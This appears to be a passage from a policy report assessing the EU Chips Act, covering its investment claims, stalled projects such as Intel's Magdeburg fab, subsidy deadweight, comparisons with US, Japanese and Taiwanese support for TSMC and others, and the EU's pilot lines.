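The Commission often says that the Chips Act has brought about more than €80 billion of investment. This figure combines just over €32 billion for the first eleven first-of-a-kind projects, €21.8 billion for the 2023 IPCEI, and about €25 billion for projects that companies have announced or are preparing, or that still await a decision. Together, these amounts come to about €79 billion.

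All three parts of the €80 billion include private money, so the total should be compared with the €86 billion that the package was meant to raise from public and private sources together. By that measure the Act is close to its goal, but nearly a third of the money belongs to projects that may never go ahead. Comparing the €80 billion with the better-known €43 billion would wrongly suggest that the Act has almost doubled its goal.

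The Commission's description of the €80 billion has also changed. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2025) said the Act had "catalysed" this amount "in investments in chip manufacturing capacity". Its 2026 evaluation more carefully calls the figure "announced or planned" and says it includes research. A few pages later, though, the evaluation describes over €80 billion as already mobilised under the factory pillar. This is wrong because some of the projects are only planned and much of the IPCEI money is for research.

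The €32 billion for the approved factories already includes state aid, so adding the €13.9 billion of aid approved for them would count that money twice. The total covers only the eight projects with published costs and leaves out the other three. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* raised the figure to over €33 billion. The increase roughly equals the aid for the ten newer projects, so the new total probably leaves out much of what those companies are spending.

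The European Court of Auditors may itself have counted the aid twice. It reported that the first four approved factories involved €10.2 billion of aid and €21 billion of private investment, which would total €31.2 billion. But the published costs of the four projects (two in Catania, one in Crolles and ESMC's) add up to only about €23 billion, which leaves the companies' own share at about €13 billion after subtracting the aid. Unless ESMC's factory costs far more than the "over €10 billion" that the Commission reports, the €21 billion must include most of the aid.

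The Commission overstates the increase in investment when it says investment is five times higher than before the Act. The figures it compares, €8.5 billion a year now and about €2.1 billion a year in 2013–2021, show a fourfold increase. The older figure covers only private investment, while the new one includes aid. Without the aid, the new figure is closer to €5 billion a year, a little more than double the old one. The new figure also counts approved plans, some of which run into the 2030s. Companies are clearly investing more than they did, but subsidies account for a large part of the increase.

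### The projects that failed or stalled

Intel announced its Magdeburg factory in March 2022, a month after the Commission proposed the Chips Act. Intel planned to make 1.5 nm chips there, which would have made the site one of the first in the world below 2 nm. Unlike Intel's other factories, Magdeburg was to work only as a foundry, making chips for other companies. Germany offered €10 billion, twice what it later gave ESMC. Intel also planned a plant in Wrocław, Poland, to package and test the chips from Magdeburg.

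Intel's project would have changed Europe's position in AI hardware more than all 21 approved projects together, and it was the only realistic way to make much progress towards the 20% target. The European Court of Auditors counted two suspended projects below 5 nm, and Intel was probably the chip maker behind both. Intel paused its European plans in September 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025.

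The immediate cause of the Magdeburg cancellation was Intel's own finances. The company was making operating losses, losing market share and cutting jobs. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, decided that Intel should stop building foundry capacity before it had customers, and Magdeburg had no committed customers. Building there was also expensive. The market researcher IDC estimates that a factory costs 45% more to build in the EU than in Taiwan.

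The European Commission presents Intel's German factory as an example of decisions "beyond the Union's control". Intel's losses were beyond its control, but in its case study the Commission also blames the lack of European demand for advanced chips. Officials could have seen this in 2022, when a Commission survey showed that European companies mainly wanted much older nodes. Germany still offered €10 billion for the plant, although neither it nor Intel could name any customers. If Intel had been healthier, it might have built the factory anyway and filled it with American orders.

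The cancellation cost the public little, because the Commission never approved the aid and the grant lapsed with the project. It also helps to explain why approved aid is lower than expected. In 2024 the Commission expected 13 first-of-a-kind projects with €26 billion of aid. Without Intel's €10 billion, that would be €16 billion, close to the €15.3 billion approved so far, although the list of projects has changed since 2024.

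Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide chips, also withdrew before it had an approved grant. In early 2023 it announced a factory at Ensdorf in the Saarland, a German state losing jobs in coal and car making, with the car supplier ZF as a partner. Sales of electric cars then grew more slowly than the industry had expected. ZF pulled out, and Wolfspeed shelved the factory in October 2024. Wolfspeed filed for US bankruptcy protection in June 2025. The plants in Catania and Rožnov depend on the same market, though their owners are larger and sell a wider range of products.

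The Crolles project shows that approval does not guarantee a factory either. In April 2023 the Commission allowed France to give €2.9 billion to STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries for a joint plant there, according to EU Reporter. STMicroelectronics has continued to expand its own production at Crolles, but GlobalFoundries reportedly held back its share of the investment, and the joint project stalled. GlobalFoundries has since obtained approval for German aid to its Dresden plant, which uses the same family of low-power processes. The Commission still includes the full €7.5 billion for Crolles in its €32 billion total, which would otherwise be under €25 billion.

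### Aid for what companies would have built anyway

Economists call a subsidy deadweight if the recipient would have done the same thing without it. The European Court of Auditors sees a real risk of this in the chip industry, where companies make most of the decisions. It is particularly concerned that companies can begin a project before the Commission has approved the aid. This saves time but favours projects whose owners are willing to go ahead without a guarantee of public money. ESMC held its groundbreaking ceremony on 20 August 2024, the day the Commission announced that it had approved the aid.

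That coincidence proves little, because ESMC already had Germany's offer and good reason to expect approval. The Commission says public money was essential for the project, and that Saxony's research institutes, suppliers and skilled workers were decisive in the choice of location. Both can be true if the subsidy brought TSMC to Europe and the existing industry brought it to Dresden. TSMC has cheaper places to build, so it seems unlikely to have come without any aid.

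Whether it needed €5 billion is harder to say. If IDC's estimate for Intel applies more widely, a plant that would cost €1 billion in Taiwan costs €1.45 billion in Europe, so the extra cost is 31% of the European price. Most grants with published figures cover a larger share than that. Aid covers about 40% of the cost of the Catania wafer plant and of Crolles, and close to half for ESMC. The ams Osram project is also at 40%, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €227 million Austrian state aid measure to support ams Osram*. The share is lower for the onsemi plant, at 27%, with €450 million of aid for a €1.64 billion investment.

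The comparison is rough because it leaves out running costs and other governments' subsidies, both of which could justify a larger grant. But onsemi agreed to build a silicon carbide plant with a much smaller share of public money than STMicroelectronics received in Catania, so some governments may have paid more than they needed to. STMicroelectronics also had a commercial reason to build its wafer plant, which will supply 40 to 50% of the wafers of this kind that it now buys from outside the EU.

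The auditors found a similar pattern in their own sample of 14 of the largest recipients, comparing the money approved for 2014–2020 with that approved for 2021–2027 up to June 2024. Public funding rose from €2.3 billion to €9.2 billion, while the companies' planned contributions rose from €6.1 billion to €14.1 billion. For each euro of public money, the companies planned to contribute about €2.70 in the first period and €1.50 in the second. One explanation consistent with these figures is that governments now fund expensive factories, which need more help than research does. Another is that companies have learned to ask for more while governments compete for them.

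The European Commission did not address deadweight in its reply to the auditors. Its defence is in its individual decisions, where it tests the incentive effect and the funding gap and requires companies to share unexpected profits. These safeguards are sensible, and governments would probably have paid more without them. But they rely on companies' forecasts, and outsiders can hardly check the calculation because the public versions of the decisions omit confidential business information. The first real evidence will be whether governments recover any money after the plants have been running for some years.

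### A few companies in five countries

The first four factory approvals account for two-thirds of all the aid that the Commission has approved under the Act. ESMC accounts for €5 billion, and the three projects involving STMicroelectronics account for another €5.2 billion. The European Court of Auditors accepts that some concentration is unavoidable because the industry has few large companies and its factories are so expensive, but it is concerned that a single delay or cancellation can upset the whole plan. Setbacks at Magdeburg and Crolles have since confirmed that concern.

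The money is just as concentrated by country. Germany has 13 of the 21 approved projects, Italy has four, Austria has two, and France and Czechia have one each. The other 22 member states have none. This is partly because the industry already clusters in places such as Dresden and Catania, where a new plant can find suppliers and engineers. A government with a small budget also could not have matched Germany's offer to ESMC. The ten approvals in 2026 have spread the money over more companies, but nine of them are for projects in Germany.

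The Commission replied that the factories rely on national resources "which can vary over time", and it called IPCEIs a crucial tool. An IPCEI includes more countries (14 in the 2023 project), but each government still pays for its own companies.

Dependence on national money affected even companies that did not ask for any. In May 2024 a chip maker applied for the status of integrated production facility without seeking state aid, because it wanted to show investors that the EU had recognised it. Commission officials decided that it did not qualify, because they tied the status to the first-of-a-kind test and the company's government had not notified any aid. The Commission now calls this an unintended consequence of the law. The status would have cost taxpayers nothing and given the EU one more factory that had to accept priority orders in a crisis.

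## Why the most advanced factories went elsewhere

TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory in Phoenix, Arizona, on 4 December 2026 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). Europe still has no factory where outside designers can order leading-edge chips, and Intel has cancelled the one it planned in Magdeburg. Germany had offered Intel €10 billion for that plant, a larger grant than TSMC received in the United States. Chip makers weigh several things besides the grant when they choose a site, above all whether customers will order enough chips to fill the factory.

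### What a leading-edge fab needs

Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips below 7 nm in volume. A government that wants such a fab has to persuade one of these three companies or spend many years creating a fourth. A newcomer can buy the machines, but experienced engineers hold the knowledge of how to run them, and trade secrets protect it, as the European Commission points out. That knowledge largely determines the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. If the yield is low, the company still pays for the whole wafer but has fewer chips to sell.

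European permits can take up to 18 months, but matching the pace of South Korea and Taiwan would save at most a year of a much longer process. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. Constructing the building is only part of this. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but did not plan to move the machines in until the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Once the machines are in place, qualifying the production lines can take up to another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

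Nearby suppliers matter because a fab's materials are hard to replace. A chip maker approves a process gas together with its exact impurities, its cylinder and its valve. If the supplier changes even the type of cylinder, engineers usually have to test the gas again, which takes weeks or months and uses up wafers. In Hsinchu, Taiwan, design firms and other technology companies have gathered around TSMC over decades, so engineers can solve such problems quickly. Dresden has a similar but smaller cluster, mostly for older processes.

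Production costs are also higher in Europe. The European Commission cites an estimate that making chips costs about 16% less in the United States or Japan than in the EU. The gap with China, Taiwan and South Korea is wider, and a fab in South Korea costs roughly half as much to build as one in the EU. Capital is the largest cost, partly because investors demand higher returns from Europe's smaller chip companies. In recent years, electricity in Europe has cost about twice as much as in the United States and China. European wages are slightly lower, but social security contributions and lower productivity outweigh that advantage.

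These costs help to explain why fabs stay in Asia, but not why TSMC chose Arizona, which a company that cared only about costs would also avoid. TSMC can afford to build there because it keeps about two-thirds of its revenue after paying for production. It expects its foreign fabs to reduce this gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later, a loss it can bear to keep its largest customers.

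Those customers cannot easily change suppliers, because engineers design an advanced chip for one foundry's process and would have to redo much of the work for another. TSMC therefore plans its capacity years ahead with its customers and with the cloud companies that buy from them. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 22%. Cars, the most important market for European chip makers, brought in 4%.

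### What an empty fab costs

The following example uses assumed numbers. A fab costs $25 billion, its owner writes off the cost evenly over five years, and it can make 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. The capital cost of each wafer is then:

*investment × (1 − subsidy share) ÷ (years × wafers a year × share of capacity used)*

| Capital cost per wafer | Full | 60% full | Half full |
|---|---|---|---|
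| No subsidy | $8,300 | $13,900 | $16,700 |
| 40% subsidy | $5,000 | $8,300 | $10,000 |

A subsidy for a given percentage of a fab's capital cost makes up for the same percentage of empty capacity. A fab with a 40% subsidy must therefore be 60% full to match the capital cost per wafer of a full fab with no subsidy. A half-full fab would need a 50% subsidy.

The same formula shows that a subsidy can offset at least the higher construction costs of a poor location. If a fab cost 45% more to build in Europe than in Taiwan, for instance, the price in the example would rise to about $36 billion. With a 40% subsidy and enough orders to fill it, the European fab would have a capital cost of about $7,250 per wafer, less than that of the unsubsidised plant in Taiwan. Making up for a lack of customers costs a government far more, and it has to pay again with each new generation of machines.

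The example leaves out interest and running costs. Including them would make an empty fab look worse, because its owner still has to pay most of the staff and keep the clean rooms running. Writing the fab off over ten years would halve every figure in the table but leave the comparison unchanged.

### TSMC in Arizona

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factory subsidies. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on a fab and its machines, as Apple World Today noted, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. The credit can be worth much more than the grants, though the grants received more attention. TSMC won a grant of up to $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion when it planned to spend $65 billion in Arizona. If all that spending qualified, even the original 25% credit would come to about $16 billion.

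Any company that meets the conditions can claim the US tax credit, which grows with its investment, whereas European companies must negotiate aid for each project. The credit is faster but gives officials less control, and it rewards companies for fabs they would have built anyway. Grants under the US CHIPS Act come with more conditions, including limits on expanding in China.

TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. At a ceremony in December, President Trump put the figure at $365 billion, and the company corrected it.

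| Arizona fab | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Built; machines going in; volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Machines due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
| Fifth | A later generation | Ground broken in December 2026; no production date |

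TSMC's first Arizona fab is a success. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell AI processor wafer made there. TSMC gives the site's output only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. It began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, so AI processors made in Phoenix must still be packaged elsewhere.

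Most of TSMC's expansion is still in Taiwan, where it plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, according to a Chinese-language report on its October 2026 earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The American programme also looks modest by Europe's own chosen measure, the share of world chip capacity. In the 2024 industry forecast cited by the European Court of Auditors, the US share rises from 12% in 2020 to 13% in 2030, a gain no larger than Europe's. The forecast predates $200 billion of TSMC's pledges, but it covers chips of every kind. The United States has gained a place at the leading edge, which its share of total wafers hardly reflects.

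### Subsidies, customers and tariffs

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, more than two years before the US CHIPS Act became law. Subsidies may still have contributed to the decision, since the company said at the time that it was relying on federal and state support. It announced the second fab in December 2022, after the law had passed, and the third in April 2024, together with the preliminary agreement on its grant. Subsidies probably mattered most in these years, when TSMC was still unsure of the cost of building and running a fab in the United States.

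The subsidy did not keep TSMC's second Arizona fab on schedule. TSMC (2022) planned to begin 3 nm production there in 2026, and later moved the date to 2028. *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Wei brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged the company to hurry. By then demand for AI chips had risen, while the subsidy had changed little.

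The two largest increases, of $100 billion each, came in March 2025 and July 2026. Neither came with comparable new grants, although the investment can qualify for the tax credit. Under the law as it stood in 2025, the credit covers only fabs whose construction begins by the end of 2026, which may help explain the December ground-breaking.

By then the US government was also using tariffs. In August 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of about 100% on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that build in the United States. A trade deal with Taiwan in January 2026 then let Taiwanese companies import chips free of special chip tariffs, up to a quantity proportional to the American capacity they build. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's July pledge as a result of this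 deal. In the same announcement, Wei thanks the administration but attributes the investment to strong demand from American customers.

Each side has a reason to prefer its own explanation. The administration wants credit for its trade policy, and TSMC does not want to tell shareholders or the public in Taiwan that it gave in to pressure. The two explanations also overlap, because a tariff on imported chips gives Apple or Nvidia a reason to ask for chips made in the US. Tariffs seem most likely to have increased the size of the pledges. They explain less about how fast TSMC builds, and Wei told investors that the schedule for the new money "will depend on the market situation".

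Two other companies are a better test of subsidies, because they received large American grants without having enough customers. Samsung delayed its fab in Taylor, Texas, when it could not find buyers for the output. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips from Samsung and chose the Taylor fab to make them. Samsung already had the site and the grant, so it was the order that revived the project.

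Intel won the largest award under the US CHIPS Act, up to $7.9 billion, but has put off its new fabs in Ohio until at least 2030, for much the same reason that it cancelled Magdeburg. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had promised but not yet paid out, some of them from a military chip programme. Intel received the cash without first having to reach the construction milestones, and the government gained an interest in Intel's survival. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* noted in October 2025 that Intel had brought its newest process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona. But Intel developed that process and built the fab before the government bought its shares, and it uses 18A mainly for its own processors.

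### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan has subsidized two very different projects. The first is TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, which TSMC owns jointly with Sony, Denso and Toyota. The government contributed up to ¥476 billion, close to half the cost. Germany is paying a similar share for ESMC's plant in Dresden, which uses the same generations of technology.

Japan got its TSMC factory sooner. Construction in Kumamoto began in April 2022 and volume production began in December 2024, less than three years later, while ESMC expects to take more than three years. Japan also had an unusually reliable customer in Sony, which makes image sensors for phone cameras and needs large numbers of this kind of chip. TSMC is still adding capacity at Kumamoto for image sensors.

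TSMC's plans for Kumamoto and Dresden may now be diverging. TSMC had a second Kumamoto fab under construction by October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In July 2026 the company listed Japan, with Taiwan and Arizona, as a location for three additional 3 nm fabs. It described Dresden only as a source of mature chips for cars and industry. Japan's promise of more subsidies for the second Kumamoto fab played a part, but TSMC attributes all three 3 nm fabs to customer demand.

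Japan's other project, Rapidus, is closer to a purely European leading-edge fab. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido, using a process from IBM and research help from imec in Belgium. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, far more than the private shareholders had put in. Rapidus made its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. This shows that public money can buy a pilot line quickly, even in a country that had fallen several generations behind. Rapidus still has to achieve good yields and win enough orders to pay for a full-sized fab, and at that stage the worked example above applies to it too.

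South Korea and Taiwan rely more on tax credits than on large grants. South Korea gives large companies a credit of up to 20% for investment in chip plants, and Taiwan gives 25% for research and 5% for advanced machinery. These incentives are smaller than those the United States offers. But both countries already have a leading manufacturer with established customers and trained engineers, so they only need to persuade it to build its next fab at home.

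The Taiwanese government paid for much of TSMC's market position. It provided almost half of the company's starting capital in 1987, and the Dutch company Philips provided more than a quarter and supplied technology. TSMC had few rivals as a pure foundry at the time and grew along with its first fabless customers. A European newcomer today would have to take orders away from TSMC.

### Europe's missing customers

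The European Commission describes a chicken-and-egg problem. Few European companies design leading-edge chips, so foundries see no reason to build a fab for them. Without a fab nearby, young design companies have to manufacture overseas, which makes each test version slower and more expensive, so fewer of them grow large enough to attract a foundry.

No EU company is among the world's 40 largest fabless firms, and EU fabless firms together have less than 1% of the market. The EU has about 4% of the world's chip designers. Its larger chip companies, such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics, design and manufacture their own products. Companies of this type account for about 97% of the EU's chip manufacturing revenue, and most of their products do not need a leading-edge process. The market researcher IBS forecast in 2024 that Europe would start 60 designs at 7 nm or below in 2026 (under 2% of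 the world total) and 194 in 2030 (about 4%). That would be fast growth, but many designs never reach high volumes.

The Commission hopes that cars and other machines will create the missing demand. It estimates that European carmakers may need powerful central processors for 6 to 8 million vehicles a year by 2030. Telecom suppliers could need up to 1 million processors, and makers of robots, industrial equipment and weapons another million in the early 2030s. The total is at most 10 million processors a year, or 100,000 wafers if each wafer yields 100 good processors, a reasonable assumption for large chips.

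The fab in the example above can make 600,000 wafers, so all this demand would fill only a sixth of it. The capital cost would then be $50,000 per wafer. Governments would have to pay about $21 billion of the $25 billion capital cost to bring this down to $8,300, the figure for a full fab. Even that estimate assumes that every European buyer would choose the European fab, although carmakers now buy such processors from Nvidia, Qualcomm and Intel's subsidiary Mobileye.

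Europe uses leading-edge chips. Data centres already account for more than 18% of its chip consumption, or roughly €10 billion a year, and the share is rising. But almost all of this money goes to American companies, which design the chips and choose the foundry. When a data centre in Frankfurt buys Nvidia processors, it adds to Nvidia's orders at TSMC but does not make a fab in Germany more viable. Many more leading-edge chips reach Europe inside phones and laptops that other companies design and assemble elsewhere.

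The circle is therefore real, but the Commission's account overstates how much a fab needs designers nearby. A fab can run on orders from abroad, as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan have done for decades. A European fab would need orders from Nvidia, Apple or AMD, and these companies would want a reason to pay more than they do in Taiwan. They have such reasons in Arizona, including tariffs and pressure from the US government. The EU has so far given them no comparable reason to buy from a European fab.

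### Leixlip

Intel's plant at Leixlip, near Dublin, shows that a leading-edge fab can operate in the EU. Its Intel 3 process is only one generation behind the newest. The plant operates despite European energy prices and labour costs because Intel provides the demand itself, as its own customer. It uses Intel 3 to make products including Xeon 6 server processors, some of which work alongside AI accelerators in data centres.

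Wei told investors in July 2026 that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, have increased the need for such general-purpose processors in data centres. Intel recently announced a further €5 billion of investment in Ireland, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*. Intel could not justify a new German foundry without customers, but it can fill the Irish site with its own production.

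Leixlip does less for Europe's supply than its technology suggests. A European start-up cannot have an AI chip made on Intel 3 there, although the plant does offer foundry services at 16 nm. Nor has the plant led to many European companies designing leading-edge chips, which casts some doubt on the idea that a fab is enough to create them. The Commission would reply, fairly, that a fab closed to outside designers was never going to do that. Leixlip does give Europe engineers who know how to run EUV machines in mass production, and any future European foundry would need them.

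### Should Europe want a leading-edge fab?

The case for a European fab rests mainly on the risk of a war over Taiwan. The European Commission cites an estimate that such a war could cost about 10% of world economic output, and Europe would immediately lose access to most advanced chips. The Commission also worries about pressure from friendlier governments, since the United States drafted and then withdrew rules that would have given some EU countries less access to AI chips than others. No private company will pay to protect the whole European economy against such events, so there is a case for public money even if the fab never makes a normal profit.

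Supporters also argue that Europe cannot rely on mature chips indefinitely. China's share of the industry's capital spending rose from 6.8% in 2012 to 42.3% in 2024, and much of its new capacity competes directly with European manufacturers. AI chips account for most of the market's growth. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the economist and former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for the EU to concentrate its resources on a single large leader in advanced chips. Given the cost of an empty fab, this is better than dividing the money among several countries, though national governments seem unlikely to agree on where to put it.

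The German Marshall Fund takes the opposite view, arguing that Europe's demand for leading-edge chips is too small and that the Commission risks trying to do too much with too little money. It recommends that Europe instead strengthen the areas where other countries already depend on it, such as chemicals, ASML's lithography machines and Zeiss's optics. It also warns that future AI models may need fewer chips, and that high energy prices and crowded power grids could limit the number of data centres in Europe.

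This argument is strong on cost and weaker on security. ASML's position may discourage other governments from cutting Europe off, but lithography machines cannot replace processors if a blockade stops shipments from Taiwan. The Netherlands also needs American cooperation to use that position freely. AI may need fewer chips in future, which is a reason to be careful, but chip makers are investing heavily in the expectation that it won't. TSMC alone plans to spend $60 to 64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026.

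A European fab would also offer only partial protection. It would still need American design software and Japanese photoresist, and AI processors would need memory from South Korea and advanced packaging, which TSMC does mostly in Taiwan. If a war closed Taiwan's ports, the fab could keep making wafers, but Europe could not turn many of them into finished AI chips. To protect against this, a government would also have to pay for packaging and stockpile memory or secure its supply. Starting with packaging would be cheaper, and the plant planned in Novara could become part of Europe's packaging capacity.

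On present numbers, critics are right about a new fab that depends on European customers. The calculation changes if an established manufacturer brings its own orders. TSMC could add a finer process in Dresden for customers from several regions, or Intel could open part of Leixlip to outside designers. Either would cost much less than starting from nothing, and a government could make its aid conditional on signed orders, which Germany did not do at Magdeburg. Neither company has announced such a plan. Wei has said that even the pace of the existing Dresden project will depend on customer demand, and TSMC is considering Texas for its next site.

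## Pilot lines, chip design and start-up funding

Imec and other European research institutes help develop each new generation of leading-edge chips, but most of the factories that use their work are in Asia and the United States. The research pillar of the Chips Act is meant to bring more of this work into production in Europe. The two largest pilot lines opened in early 2026, but no company has announced a European factory for the most advanced process being developed on them since Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg.

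### Research that leaves Europe

The European Court of Auditors examined three completed projects from an earlier EU research partnership. Two, TAKEMI5 and PIN3S, developed machines and process steps for chips at 5 nm and 3 nm. A Dutch equipment maker led both, with about 25 partners in each. The auditors found that chip makers use the resulting equipment mainly outside the EU. They could not find out how many EUV machines had gone to European chip makers, though Intel had announced that it was using them in Ireland.

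The third project, ADMONT, had the opposite result. A German chip maker led the work on 350 nm chips for uses such as energy and health care. The project raised wafer capacity at one European plant by 400% and brought some packaging steps back from Asia, but it missed some targets, including those for yield. ADMONT's leader wanted the process for its own production, whereas almost all the buyers of 5 nm and 3 nm equipment were abroad. Three projects are a small sample, and all predate the Act, but the same explanation fits the industry as a whole.

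Selling research abroad still brings in revenue and keeps skilled engineers in Europe. Luc Van den hove, imec's chief executive, argued at the opening of its new pilot line that such facilities create "reverse dependencies" on Europe, as IO+'s *New chip pilot line aims to deliver on Europe's tech sovereignty* reported. A foreign chip maker that needs European machines has a reason to keep trading with Europe. This gives Europe bargaining power, but it could not have supplied the chips that carmakers needed to restart their assembly lines in 2021.

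### The five pilot lines

The EU is paying €1.83 billion towards five pilot lines, and national governments are adding €1.86 billion.

| Pilot line | Coordinator | Technology | EU funding (€ million) | National funding (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoIC | imec, Belgium | Logic chips beyond 2 nm | 700.0 | 700.0 |
| FAMES | CEA-Leti, France | FD-SOI, a low-power process | 414.7 | 414.7 |
| APECS | Fraunhofer, Germany | Combining different chips in one package | 366.4 | 366.4 |
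| WBG | CNR, Italy | Power chips, including silicon carbide | 160.2 | 191.0 |
| PIXEurope | ICFO, Spain | Photonic chips, which work with light | 189.9 | 189.9 |

Technology from some of these lines has an obvious route into European factories. GlobalFoundries in Dresden and STMicroelectronics in Crolles already make FD-SOI chips, and the subsidised plants in Catania and Rožnov will make silicon carbide chips. New packaging techniques could go to Novara or Erfurt. There is no obvious European factory to use the technology from NanoIC, the most expensive line.

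The Chips Joint Undertaking invited applications for the first four pilot lines in December 2023, less than three months after the Act took effect. It could act quickly because the Commission had already discussed the technologies with the leading research institutes. Applicants had three months to prepare complex bids, and the European Court of Auditors noted that few organisations could compete. The auditors did not dispute the choice of technologies, and the companies and institutes they interviewed wanted the lines. Negotiations then took longer than planned because the parties had to agree on who would own the machines and what users would pay.

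FAMES opened in Grenoble on 30 January 2026 (Trueman, 2026, *EU launches NanoIC pilot line to oversee development of sub-2nm chips*), and NanoIC opened in Leuven on 9 February. The European Commission expects all five lines to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, although late machine deliveries have delayed parts of them. Other European pilot facilities are at an earlier stage. In Eindhoven, the Dutch research institute TNO is building a plant for photonic chips, and in September 2026 its builders were a month from installing the cleanrooms (Brouwers, 2026, *From first pile to highest point in 142 days*).

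The Commission has added two smaller programmes to help companies use the results. One provides €50 million to move advanced packaging from the pilot lines into industry. The other offers €30 million to establish a European supply of a special wafer for 7 nm FD-SOI chips by 2030. If the second succeeds, FD-SOI, which European companies already manufacture, could reach the threshold of the leading edge. That seems a more realistic route for them than starting at 2 nm.

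Six more pilot lines will make quantum chips, each with about €25 million from the EU and nearly as much from national governments. Each line uses a different way of building a quantum computer, because nobody yet knows which will work best. The Commission treats the lines as long-term research and does not expect them to make European industry more competitive soon.

### What a company can do at NanoIC

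NanoIC has a budget of €2.5 billion. Industry is paying the €1.1 billion that governments do not cover, and ASML is the largest private contributor, according to Techzine's *Imec opens NanoIC line for ultra-advanced chips*. The line is the first European facility to use ASML's most advanced EUV machine, known as High NA, which prints finer patterns than earlier models. When the line opened, Imec (2026) expected the machine to arrive in mid-March.

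NanoIC gives start-ups and universities a process design kit, so they can begin working on designs without handling wafers. The kit is a set of rules, models and software files that describe how the transistors and wires of a given manufacturing process behave. Engineers use it to lay out a circuit and simulate its speed and power consumption. Foundries provide similar kits for processes they can run, while NanoIC's "pathfinding" kits are for exploring processes still in development. Imec has added memory blocks to its 2 nm kit so users can study a complete system on a chip.

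Other NanoIC kits cover the connections between chips in a package, which matter a great deal for AI. In November 2026 imec announced a reference process for silicon interposers, the shared bases in packages such as TSMC's CoWoS (Bezemer, 2026, *Imec komt met referentieproces voor silicium-interposers*). A European packaging company would have to turn such a process into a reliable production line before it could relieve the packaging bottleneck.

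Established companies instead use the line to test new equipment, materials and processes. An equipment maker can install a machine and see how it performs alongside the others, and a chemical supplier can check whether a new material causes defects. Tyndall National Institute's *NanoIC Pilot Line* also lists foundries as intended users, for evaluating new equipment and improved processes. According to the European Commission, equipment and materials suppliers were already using the pilot lines in 2025. NanoIC's earliest commercial results will probably come from this kind of use, and many of them will help foreign fabs, as those of TAKEMI5 and PIN3S did.

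### From pilot line to volume production

The NanoIC pilot line costs about a tenth as much as a leading-edge fab, and engineers use it for experiments. A fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, making the same products on many identical machines, and its engineers trace each recurring fault until the yield is high enough to make a profit. Engineers can't gain this experience on a pilot line whose recipes keep changing, so a manufacturer would have to repeat much of the work in its own fab.

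Europe also lacks a company to do it. A start-up that has tried out a design with NanoIC's kit must therefore adapt it to a foreign foundry's process before it can sell any chips. Imec's design service, IC-Link, helps with this step. In September 2026 it began to offer a cloud system that gives small teams access to TSMC's advanced nodes without needing their own secure computing system, according to IO+'s *TSMC opent deur voor chipstartups via IC-Link van imec* (2026). For a start-up that wants to sell a product soon, this service is probably more useful than the pilot line.

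NanoIC is also far from complete. At the opening, imec had not started building a second new cleanroom of 4,000 square metres, twice the size of the one it had just finished. It plans to install more than a hundred machines over five years, at its own site and at partner institutes in five other countries. The Commission gives late 2026 as the date for full capacity, so it can only mean the full capacity of a first stage.

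Access may also be a problem. Tyndall, one of the partner institutes, describes NanoIC as offering "low-barrier access", but small companies told the European Commission that access to the pilot lines was difficult and prohibitively expensive. They were describing the lines in general, before NanoIC and FAMES had formally opened, so conditions may have improved since. The complaint is still serious because large companies have other ways to test a process.

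### What respondents thought

The Commission's main evidence that this pillar works is its public consultation, in which 89% of respondents said the pillar partly or fully met its goals. A smaller share, 59% of 96 respondents, said the five pilot lines partly or fully supported the move from laboratory to factory, and only 14% chose "fully".

These figures are the opinions of people who chose to take part, so they are weak evidence of results. Research organisations gave the most favourable answers, and 13 of 17 said that the lines helped to close the gap. The European Commission finds this reassuring because these organisations are closest to the work, but they also run the lines and receive the money. All the respondents answered before the two largest lines had opened, so most were judging a plan. Counting the processes that European factories adopt from the pilot lines would be a better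 test, but the Commission acknowledges that it is too early for that.

### Why Europe has few fabless companies

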